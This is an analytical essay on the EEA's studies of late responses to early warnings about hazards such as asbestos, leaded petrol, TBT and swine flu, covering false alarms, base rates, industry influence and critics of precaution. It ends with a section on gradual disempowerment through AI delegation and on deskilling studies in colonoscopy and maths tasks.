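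The review's definition of a false positive also leaves out alarms that governments didn't act on, so the 5 per cent is not the share of warnings that prove false. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies later found no link, and in 2004 ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for the finding. Meanwhile, the claim had frightened parents, and fewer British children received the vaccine. This false alarm did harm, but the review does not count it as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

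This exclusion is reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but it means the review is not evidence that 95 per cent of warnings are sound.

The small number of false positives also depends on how much proof governments required. Hansen and Tickner themselves point out that court challenges and cost-benefit tests make it hard for American and European agencies to act quickly, as the benzene case showed. If regulators usually act only on strong evidence, few of their actions will be mistaken. But that low error rate doesn't show how many mistakes they would make if they acted on weaker evidence, which the precautionary principle recommends and its critics worry about.

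Needless restrictions may also be hard to discover. Once a product is off the market, companies have little reason to pay for studies of its safety, so the evidence for "high confidence" may never appear. Hansen and Tickner say the scares in their four cases instead led to a great deal of research, but that research is partly why people could identify those cases as false positives.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University produced the closest available measure of how often warnings are wrong. He reviewed 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971, long enough ago for later evidence to settle many of them. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. Even if these cases were a random sample of warnings, there are so few that the true rate could easily be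 anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent. They were also all prominent enough to become public disputes, and less prominent warnings might have a different rate.

Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when other health scares were not already in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* did not fit them. She was not working at a scientific institution when she wrote the book, and she published it when the public was already worried about other chemicals.

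### Why rare hazards produce many false alarms

Even a good test will produce mostly false alarms if few of the things it examines are dangerous. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suspected hazards are real, and that a test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time for both real hazards and harmless ones. It will raise the alarm for 45 of the 50 real hazards and for 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, will be true.

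The result depends heavily on how many of the suspects are real:

| Real hazards among 1,000 suspects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. People who hear that it is "90 per cent accurate" may assume that an alarm is 90 per cent likely to be right, but this is true only when half of the suspected hazards are real. Deciding how much to trust a warning requires an estimate of how common real hazards are among similar cases, and for a new technology there may be no similar cases.

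If officials retest the 140 alarms with an equally good method, about 41 true alarms and 10 false ones will remain, so roughly 80 per cent will be right. This assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. If both rely on the same rats, as two saccharin studies might, the second may repeat the first one's error. A second test also takes time, and it would wrongly clear four or five more real hazards.

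Real studies are often worse at detecting hazards than this example assumes. In 2008 Boffetta and colleagues argued that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, is especially prone to false positives. Blair, Saracci and colleagues replied in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (2009) that the same weaknesses also produce false negatives. Philippe Grandjean, who helped to edit the EEA's 2013 volume, co-wrote the reply.

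Their most convincing example concerns errors in recording who was exposed. Suppose a hazard at work raises the risk of lung cancer by 50 per cent, and 20 per cent of workers are exposed. If researchers mistakenly put 20 per cent of each group in the other, the groups become more alike, and the study will show an increase of only about 20 per cent, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

Blair and colleagues also point out that people don't usually act on a single study. In a paper linking coffee to pancreatic cancer, for example, the researchers asked for more data, and later work soon made the link look unlikely. This is a good answer to the charge that epidemiologists mislead governments, but it is less reassuring about the public, who may hear only about the first study.

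### When to act on a doubtful warning

Even if about two-thirds of alarms are false, a government can use the rule for closing a suspect pump to decide whether to act on one. It should act when *p*, the probability that the hazard is real given the warning, is above *C* / (*C* + *H*). *C* is the cost of a needless measure minus any side benefits, and *H* is the harm that action would have prevented minus what the action would have cost.

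In the invented example *p* is 32 per cent, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile if *H* is more than about twice *C*. Suppose a needless action wastes 1 unit and a missed hazard loses 10. Acting on all 140 alarms wastes 95 units, while ignoring them all loses 450. A government that acts will be wrong about two times out of three, and critics will have many mistakes to cite, but it will still do much better than one that waits. If a needless action wastes 10 units and a missed hazard loses 1, the government should ignore the alarms or look for better evidence.

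The same calculation applies to the swine flu decision. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If a new pandemic had been similar and vaccination had prevented half of the damage, it would have saved about $1.95 billion. The needless programme cost about $225 million, so *H* is the remaining $1.725 billion and the threshold is about 12 per cent. For deaths alone, with 25 caused by the vaccine and 16,500 that it would have prevented, the threshold is less than 0.2 per cent.

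Given what scientists believed in March 1976, it was reasonable to put the probability of a pandemic above 12 per cent. Sencer and Millar defend the decision on similar grounds, saying that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Hansen and Tickner also say that, even with hindsight, the decision was not obviously wrong. A decision can be good even if the alarm behind it turns out to be false.

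This calculation compares vaccination only with doing nothing, but the government could also have made the vaccine and stored it. If no pandemic came, storage would have cost most of the manufacturing budget but caused no injuries and few lawsuits. If one did come, people would have died while waiting for the vaccine. The actual programme reached 45 million people in ten weeks, less than a quarter of the population, so Sencer's worry about delay was well founded. According to its minutes, the committee never properly discussed storage. Hansen and Tickner argue that it should have, and that decision-makers should hear about disagreement among experts.

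The probability also changes over time. By December, with no sign of the virus spreading, it was much lower than in March, and the known risk of vaccination was higher because of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Officials were right to stop, but they could have decided in advance when they would reconsider and what evidence would change their minds. One lesson Sencer and Millar list is that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has made it his own.

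## What the cases share and where they differ

Britain introduced asbestos dust rules in 1931, 33 years after the first warning, and banned asbestos in 1999, 101 years after it. For every other hazard, too, the length of the delay depends on which response is counted. The table gives both the shorter and the longer delay for the five hazards already described and for three more from the EEA volumes: lead in petrol, the pregnancy drug DES, and tributyltin (TBT), a ship paint ingredient that made female sea snails grow male sex organs.

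| Hazard | First warning | First rule | Years | Effective rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust rules | 33 | 1999, British ban | 101 |
| Benzene | 1897 | 1941, voluntary American limit of 100 ppm | 44 | 1987, US legal limit of 1 ppm | 90 |
| PCBs | 1937 | 1972, Swedish ban on open uses | 35 | 1979, end of US production | 42 |
| BSE | 1986 | 1988, British feed ban | 2 | 1996, stricter British controls | 10 |
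| CFCs | 1974 | By 1978, North American limits on spray cans | 4 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1970s, US reductions | About 50 | By 2012, nearly worldwide phase-out | About 90 |
| DES | 1953 | About 1973, first bans | About 20 | About 1983, later bans | About 30 |
| TBT | 1970 | 1982, French ban for small boats | 12 | 2008, worldwide ban on ships | 38 |

The dates for lead come from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Most of the dates for TBT come from Santillo, Johnston and Langston's *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, and the date of the worldwide TBT ban comes from Coastal Wiki. The DES dates are approximate because the European Environment Agency says only that countries banned the drug 20 to 30 years after trials in 1953 showed it was harmful.

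The median delay is about 27 years to the first rule and 40 years to an effective one, but the end points are not really comparable. The count for asbestos ends with one country's ban, and the count for TBT ends with a worldwide ban. Counted worldwide, the delay for asbestos is 128 years and still growing. The delay for leaded petrol would be only two years if the count ended when New York State banned it, after factory workers died in 1924. That figure would be misleading, because leaded petrol went on to dominate the American market for half a century.

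The length of a delay depends just as much on which warning it is counted from. Sweden's PCB rule came 35 years after the 1937 meeting about sick factory workers, but only six years after Jensen reported PCBs in wildlife. Researchers described the deformed snails in 1970 and 1971, but nobody could identify the cause until instruments improved about ten years later. France then acted almost at once.

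Governments seem to have responded faster to warnings made since 1970. Some of the improvement is probably real, since few countries had environment agencies before then. But the first volume came out in 2001, when a warning from 1974 was only 27 years old. A response that would take 50 years was still unfinished, and would have been hard to recognise as late.

### The twelve lessons

The EEA's editors drew twelve lessons from the 2001 cases. The table groups them by the failure each is meant to prevent and keeps their original numbers.

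| What went wrong | Lessons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was looking for the harm | 1. Respond to ignorance as well as risk and uncertainty. 2. Pay for long-term monitoring and research into early warnings. 3. Search for blind spots in the science. | British experts foresaw problems with antibiotics in farm animals in the 1960s, but the research they called for waited until the 1990s. |
| People who knew something useful had no influence | 4. Reduce obstacles between disciplines. 8. Use lay and local knowledge. 11. Reduce obstacles within institutions. | Experts on engines and air pollution supported the petrol additive MTBE, and largely disregarded what others knew about its effect on water. |
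| Officials assessed too little | 5. Allow for real-world conditions. 6. Check the claimed benefits as well as the risks. 7. Compare the alternatives. | The 1953 trials also showed that DES did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of women, but companies kept marketing it. |
| Interested parties had too much influence | 9. Take account of different groups' values. 10. Keep regulators independent. | The United States temporarily lifted a ban on DES for fattening livestock in 1974, after pressure from farmers. |
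| Officials waited for too much proof | 12. Act when there are reasonable grounds for concern. | American regulators spent ten years defending a stricter benzene limit. |

Most of these lessons are about officials finding out more, which can conflict with the twelfth, which is to avoid trying to find out too much. For example, intensive research into crashes in bird populations on the North American Great Lakes kept raising new possible causes, and the uncertainty grew.

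The agency's explanation is that the Great Lakes researchers were working in the opposite direction from most of the others. When officials start with a chemical and ask what it might do, each new discipline adds possible harms, which strengthens the argument for caution. The Great Lakes researchers started with dead birds and asked what killed them, so each new discipline added possible causes and weakened the argument against any one chemical. This suggests that an industry facing the second kind of inquiry can sincerely call for more research and benefit from the delay.

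### Five causes of delay

**Nobody commissioned monitoring.** Officials seem to have assumed that serious harm would become obvious in time to correct it. British researchers could have done mortality studies of asbestos workers decades before anyone did. Lack of funding was part of the problem. Gee's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency reports that the EU spent about 3 per cent of its €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on possible hazards. Between 1992 and 2002, the US Department of Agriculture spent about 1 per cent of its $1.8 billion for biotechnology on risk research. Far more researchers were therefore looking for uses than for problems, though this doesn't prove neglect, because testing a product may be cheaper than developing it.

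**The people who gave the warning had to prove it.** Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were causing serious environmental damage, but British officials did not accept the causal link until 1985. How long proof takes depends largely on how rare the harm is. For DES, vinyl chloride (an ingredient of plastics) and the pesticide DBCP, between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer or of low sperm counts were enough for quick action. Four cases of a disease are overwhelming evidence when doctors expect 0.01, but four extra cases are well within normal variation (about 10 either way) when they expect 100. A chemical that causes a common disease can therefore kill far more people before anyone can prove the link.

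**The gains were concentrated, while the costs were spread out and came later.** Suppose a product earns one company 10 million a year and costs each of 5 million people 4 a year. The harm is twice the profit, but hardly anyone will campaign over a loss of 4, while the company can reasonably spend millions defending its product. Delay makes this worse, because at a discount rate of 7 per cent, harm worth 100 in 30 years counts as only about 13 today. A minister who expects to leave office in five years may not count it at all.

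TBT boat paint in Arcachon Bay, on the French Atlantic coast, is the opposite case. It had nearly wiped out a local snail by the late 1970s, but Santillo and colleagues doubt that this would have led to much action, because the snail was a pest that ate oysters. Then the oysters stopped reproducing. The annual harvest fell from at least 10,000 tonnes to 3,000 by 1981, and France banned TBT on boats under 25 metres the next year. The losses fell immediately on an organised industry, and many boat owners were local people who wanted it to survive. Large ships went on using the paint for another 26 years. The harm they caused was spread along many coasts, and one country could do little about it. The commission that monitors the north-east Atlantic found a marked improvement in the snails' reproductive condition after the bans (OSPAR, 2022).

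**Regulators depended on the industry's data.** Companies usually know their own products best and are often the first to see a problem. But regulators who have no other source can't tell what is missing from the company's data. In the 1990s, the chemical company Bayer relied almost entirely on its own research to argue that its insecticide Gaucho did not harm bees. Le Menestrel and Rode point out in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that some agencies also had conflicting duties, as Britain's agriculture ministry did over BSE. The US Department of Energy was responsible both for producing nuclear weapons cheaply and for protecting workers from beryllium, a toxic metal used to make them.

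**Powerful people attacked the critics.** In the 1760s the physician George Baker traced outbreaks of severe stomach pain in Devon to lead in the cider presses. Clergymen, mill owners and other doctors condemned him, because cider was the county's main export. In the 1930s the Californian authorities dismissed scientists who had criticised the management of the sardine fishery. Attacks like these delay action on a hazard and probably discourage other people from reporting the next one.

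These causes reinforce each other. An agency that has commissioned no monitoring needs the company's data. If those data show no harm, critics find it harder to meet the required level of proof.

### Why companies disregarded warnings

Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed the cases in both EEA volumes and found that in virtually all of them companies expected to make more money by carrying on. That expectation doesn't set these cases apart, because companies also expect to profit from harmless products. More usefully, they distinguish business actions, such as continuing to sell a product, from political actions, which try to change what regulators and the public believe. Others can still investigate a doubtful product while a company keeps selling it, but if the company also funds favourable research or lobbies the regulator, it makes it harder for anyone to find out whether the product is safe.

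Companies can distort the evidence without faking any results. Suppose a chemical is harmful, but a small study has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the harm. If a company pays for ten such studies, about eight will find nothing. A reader who counts studies will conclude that the evidence favours safety by eight to two, although these are the results one would expect from a harmful chemical. The tobacco industry also published the proceedings of conferences it had organised, which other writers could cite like any other publication even though they usually had no peer review.

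Greed and dishonesty are only part of the explanation. Bill Sells, a former manager at the asbestos company Johns Manville, described its executives as good people who had fostered a culture of self-deception and denial. Psychologists have found that people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour, often without noticing. Early warnings are nearly always ambiguous, so they are easy to misread in this way. If Sells is right, penalties for lying would not have been enough, because many of the managers had also deceived themselves.

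Johns Manville later behaved very differently. In 1986 it learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer, and labelled it a possible carcinogen against its lawyers' advice. About five years later it became clear that the excess of cancers was too small to justify the label, but the company still benefited from having been open about the risk. One example doesn't show that companies usually benefit from precaution, and Johns Manville had unusually good reasons to be careful because asbestos had just bankrupted it.

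Johnson & Johnson, which made products in spray cans, stopped using CFCs in 1977, eight years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Companies that use a chemical can often switch to another one, but its manufacturer may lose the whole business. Officials might therefore learn more about substitutes by asking a chemical's customers than by asking its manufacturer.

One proposed remedy is an assurance bond, a deposit that a company pays before starting a risky activity and loses if the activity causes harm. The bond lets managers see the possible cost when they make the decision. It also requires someone to estimate the possible damage, which is hardest for hazards that nobody has foreseen.

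### Leaded petrol

All five causes of delay appear in the history of leaded petrol. In the early 1920s General Motors sold fewer cars than Ford and wanted to compete with a more powerful engine, but the engine "knocked" because the petrol ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, who later invented CFCs, found that adding tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Ethanol was also available, and experts judged it equally effective and cleaner, but according to Needleman and Gee it was likely to be much less profitable.

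People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground in busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the chairman of General Motors whether anyone had considered this. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

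General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the fuel on animals. In 1924 the company joined DuPont and Standard Oil to create the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive and left the word "lead" out of its name. The corporation had the right to comment on and approve the bureau's reports before publication, and the bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part. He wanted an unbiased investigation and thought nobody should sell the additive widely without absolute proof that it was safe for the public. Soon afterwards he lost his contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil.

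In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. The day after the fifth laboratory worker died, the bureau published its finding that the animal tests showed no danger to the public. Critics, including the Surgeon General, thought the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. One of them was Cecil Drinker, who later studied PCBs.

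The deaths were weaker evidence against leaded petrol than they look, because the workers had handled the concentrated additive, while people in the street would breathe tiny amounts of lead from exhaust. But the Surgeon General had already pointed out that lead poisoning often results from small daily doses that accumulate, so the low level in the air offered little reassurance.

At a one-day conference in 1925, many experts warned about the effects of leaded petrol on public health. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Sales went ahead, which in practice reversed Henderson's rule, because companies could sell leaded petrol until somebody proved that it harmed the public.

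This rule could have worked if someone independent had been looking for harm. But according to Le Menestrel and Rode, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors carried out and funded all the relevant research for more than 40 years. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) calls Kehoe the industry's designated spokesman. The Oxford Lead Symposium records that he described the possible hazards as "hypothetical in character". The hazards remained hypothetical largely because no outsider had tested them.

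The industry also claimed that the lead in people's blood was normal, which was true only in the sense that almost everyone had it. If everyone in a country breathes lead, there is no unexposed group, and comparing people with average and slightly above-average levels will miss most of the harm. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists used preindustrial levels for comparison instead, and showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. Clair Patterson, a leading figure in this research, told the US Congress in 1966 that health agencies were violating their duties by letting industry help decide whether public health was in danger.

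Health concerns were only part of what finally ended the use of leaded petrol. Lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes. The US Environmental Protection Agency feared that manufacturers would develop converters without platinum, so it also ordered lead reductions on health grounds. Companies fought the rules in court and lost. At the peak in the mid-1970s, cars in the United States and Europe emitted about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly as the lead in the air fell.

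Even by the standards of 1925, the decision is hard to defend. Under the rule for closing a suspect pump, officials should act on weaker evidence when the consequences of acting needlessly are small, and here ethanol was available as an alternative. Perhaps ethanol would have been more expensive or less practical than its supporters thought. Officials could still have allowed leaded petrol in only a few cities and had independent scientists measure the lead in residents' blood. That would have cost little and might have settled the question within a few years.

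### What the chosen cases can show

The editors chose most of the cases because they already knew that the hazard was real, so it is risky to treat the features the cases share as signs of a sound warning. Suppose companies dispute 90 per cent of sound warnings about their products and 90 per cent of unsound ones. A historian who studies only the sound warnings will find a dispute in nine cases out of ten, and may well conclude, wrongly, that companies' denials are a sign of danger. Health agencies also disputed Wakefield's claim about the MMR vaccine, and they were right.

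The warnings were also identified in hindsight. Lucy Deane listed asbestos among four dusty trades in 1898, but the EEA chapter follows only asbestos. Judging how good her warnings were would require finding out what happened in the other three. Historians can also date a first warning too early, as Koppe and Keys do when they count the skin disease of 1899 as a warning about PCBs.

*In conclusion*, the last chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, says that most of the hazards turned out to do more kinds of harm than people first thought, and at lower doses, a pattern it calls "harm expansion". Lead, for example, first caused concern because it lowered children's intelligence, and researchers now also link it to heart disease in adults. The pattern is real in these cases, but a hazard that proved less harmful on closer study would have been less likely to get a chapter.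 Scientists also study known poisons more closely than other substances, so they find more of the poisons' effects.

People in current disputes sometimes forget how the cases were selected. *Comment on "5G mobile networks and health"*, which criticizes a review of research on radio waves, cites the EEA volumes as showing that earlier precaution would have prevented disease and deaths in every case. That would be true of almost any collection of hazards known to be harmful, so it does not make 5G more likely to be harmful.

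According to The Pump Handle, the editors quoted a philosopher of history who held that history offers insight rather than scientific rules. This seems a fair description of what the volumes do well. For example, the minute recording why MacGregor refused to pay for destroying sick cattle is good evidence about that decision, regardless of how the editors chose the case.

Comparisons between countries are better still, because they show different responses to the same hazard and evidence. The United States kept sheep with scrapie out of food in the 1970s, while Britain didn't. Norway accepted the evidence on acid rain nine years before Britain did. Britain was exporting much of its pollution, and became more receptive after finding damage to its own buildings. These contrasts support the idea that who gains and who loses affects how much proof a government demands, but they can't show how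 often governments are right to demand it.

### The critics and the EEA's replies

R. L. Maynard, reviewing the first volume in 2002, called it useful and agreed that some of the early warnings should have received more attention. But he found it odd that the editors had looked for false positives at all. Companies abandon many drugs after worrying laboratory results, for example, and nobody will ever know whether those drugs would have harmed patients. The EEA later reviewed 88 alleged false positives and found a few real ones, which partly answers his objection, but his argument may well explain why it found so few.

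Maynard also complained that the editors offered no method for judging the strength of evidence or weighing costs against benefits. He asked whether governments should ban all organophosphorus compounds. High doses of some damage the nervous system, and low doses might too, but organophosphorus insecticides protect crops and public health. Gee's scale of proof, published in 2013, helps with judging the strength of evidence. It doesn't help with weighing costs against benefits, because it doesn't specify how strong the evidence needs to be in a particular case.

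Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every side of a decision carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky actions also forbids most precautions and gives no guidance. Banning an insecticide, for example, may lead to more malaria. Gee's definition avoids this problem because it requires officials to consider the pros and cons of both action and inaction. But this makes the precautionary principle much closer to ordinary cost-benefit thinking. It still differs in that officials may act on weaker evidence and shouldn't treat a lack of proof as a reason to wait.

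The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, noticing mistakes and correcting them. If governments block new technologies in advance, people also lose the safety that some of those technologies would have brought. The argument is strong when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. Officials noticed the side effect of the swine flu vaccine within about ten weeks and stopped the vaccinations. The mistakes with asbestos took 40 years to appear, and nobody could undo the mistakes with PCBs.

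The EEA's editors say that asbestos, CFCs and PCBs did more harm because each had a near monopoly, so nobody had developed good alternatives. They want several technologies to compete, so that society can drop one that goes wrong. Wildavsky could have accepted that, but he would probably have been less willing to let regulators bring it about.

The editors' main reply to their critics is that a government can lift a restriction if the warning proves false, whereas the damage from ignoring a correct warning may be permanent. Society loses only the benefits it would have had while the restriction was in place. They conclude that more false alarms would be "a price that is well worth paying". They had also conceded, in the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume, that too much precaution can lead to lost innovation and lost lines of research.

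The two mistakes do differ for PCBs and the ozone layer, but not for every restriction. A death caused by a five-year delay to a useful vaccine is also permanent. The argument works best when the possible harm would build up where nobody can reach it and the product's benefits can wait. It also depends on the number of false alarms, and finding 4 real ones among 88 cases that critics had picked is weak evidence of how many there would be.

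Governments may also use precaution as an excuse to seek economic advantage. A reviewer of the textbook *Environmental Health* complained that its chapter on the precautionary principle ignored a record of such misuse. The EU's ban on hormones in beef is an obvious case to examine, because it went against the advice of the EU's own scientific committee and protected European farmers from American imports. Gee, however, counts the ban as a success for precaution.

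### Scoring warnings forward

Maynard ended his review by saying that there is no way of knowing how often regulators get things right. A register of warnings could provide one. It would record each warning when it appeared, with its source, the harm it predicted, how likely that harm seemed, and a date for checking the prediction. The rules for including warnings would have to be fixed in advance so that nobody could leave out embarrassing ones. The register would show what share of warnings prove right, how long governments take to act on sound and unsound warnings, and whether features such as industry opposition distinguish the two.

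Mazur's 31 controversies came closer to this than the EEA volumes because he included warnings that proved false, but he too chose them in retrospect. The EEA's 2013 volume offers a possible start, since it named several warnings that were still unresolved, including those about mobile phones, nanotechnology, genetically modified food and bisphenol A (a chemical in some plastics). However, the editors chose warnings they took seriously, so scoring these would test the editors' judgement rather than warnings in general.

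A register would also mislead people who read it too early. Suppose it lists 100 warnings, of which 40 are sound. After 13 years scientists might have confirmed 10 of the sound ones and found 30 of the others to be false alarms, leaving 60 undecided. Only 25 per cent of the settled warnings would then be sound, compared with 40 per cent of all the warnings, because harms with a long latency take the longest to confirm. Looking back at known disasters makes warnings seem more reliable than they are, but a young register could easily have the opposite effect.

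The register could also record follow-up studies and show how much each one changed the probability of harm. *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, a paper on magnetic fields from power lines and childhood leukaemia, cites a comparison of first epidemiological results to medical screening tests, which doctors follow up before deciding on treatment.

Warnings are probably hardest to judge when people acted on them. If a government bans a chemical and nobody falls ill, either the ban worked or the chemical was harmless. The best evidence would come from places that responded differently. Britain allowed TBT on small boats for five years after France banned it, and in that time British researchers found deformed snails in every population they examined in south-west England.

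## Warnings about delegating decisions to AI, and the responses so far

AI delegation means handing decisions or work that people used to do to AI systems, with less human checking. It ranges from asking a chatbot to draft an apology to giving a program a long research task to carry out alone. The EEA's questions about warnings, responses, and costs and benefits already have partial answers for AI delegation. People who stop practising a skill may lose it, and researchers have begun to measure this. A more serious warning, that humanity could lose its influence over economies and governments, is still a prediction.

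### From plant operators to whole societies

The date of the first warning depends on which harm is meant. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for people to step in, so people should make sure the goals they gave a machine were the ones they really wanted. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automated the routine work and left operators to deal with rare emergencies, but without the routine work the operators lost the practice they needed to do so. Her point applies wherever a person is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, including a chatbot's.

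Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them partly on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because all three need people's work and cooperation.
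3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, economies, cultures and states will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where companies or governments already profit from things that hurt people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one area to another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.
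6. If all three drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or change outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

People have some influence over their government without trying, because it depends on their taxes, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 90 of them from ordinary people. If a tenth of the population refuses to pay, the government loses 9 units and has to take notice. If AI companies come to provide most of the revenue and people only 10 units, the same protest costs the government 1 unit. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to rely less on their citizens and respond to them less. The comparison supports their argument, but Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can apparently survive such a change.

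Companies and governments might hand over control even if few people wanted them to. A firm that insists on human checks may lose customers to a faster one without them, and governments worry about falling behind their rivals. People who expect AI to take over a job are also less likely to train for it, which increases the need for AI to do it. The obvious remedies can create new problems. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them.

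In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so economic growth would not reveal the problem. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it so far. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, despite much automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will be different because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, while earlier machines took over particular tasks. If they're wrong about that, the third step of the argument fails. Sceptics also object to the assumption of uninterrupted AI progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in this and similar scenarios.

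*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gave governments a milder warning. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the report warned that people may rely on AI even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, and that using AI may change how people keep up their skills. Its evidence on skills included a study of doctors in Poland.

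### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers judge doctors by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on.

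The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, not 6 per cent as Inside Privacy describes it.

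The later group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The rate still fell after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), a Stanford specialist, points out in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences between the patients could remain, and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but there were too few to rule out a modest fall.

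A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

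| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the remaining gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian results make a loss that large look unlikely but are compatible with a smaller one.

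The results may differ because AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they had little reason to depend on it. The two studies also used different AI systems and measures. Yuichi Mori worked on both, so they don't come from opposing groups of researchers. I think the Polish result is a good reason to keep checking, but it does not establish an effect.

### Experiments with students and volunteers

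Randomised experiments control better for differences between people, but most are very short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to solve fraction problems. About half could ask an AI assistant, which already had the correct answers. After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

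Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak students remained in the AI group.

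Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment, in which they tested everyone before offering any help. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent. The gap was a third of its original size, though still larger than chance would usually produce. The difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance, so this experiment does not establish that AI made people give up more easily.

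What people asked the AI for may matter more than whether they used it. Most of the AI group in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, so the ones who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

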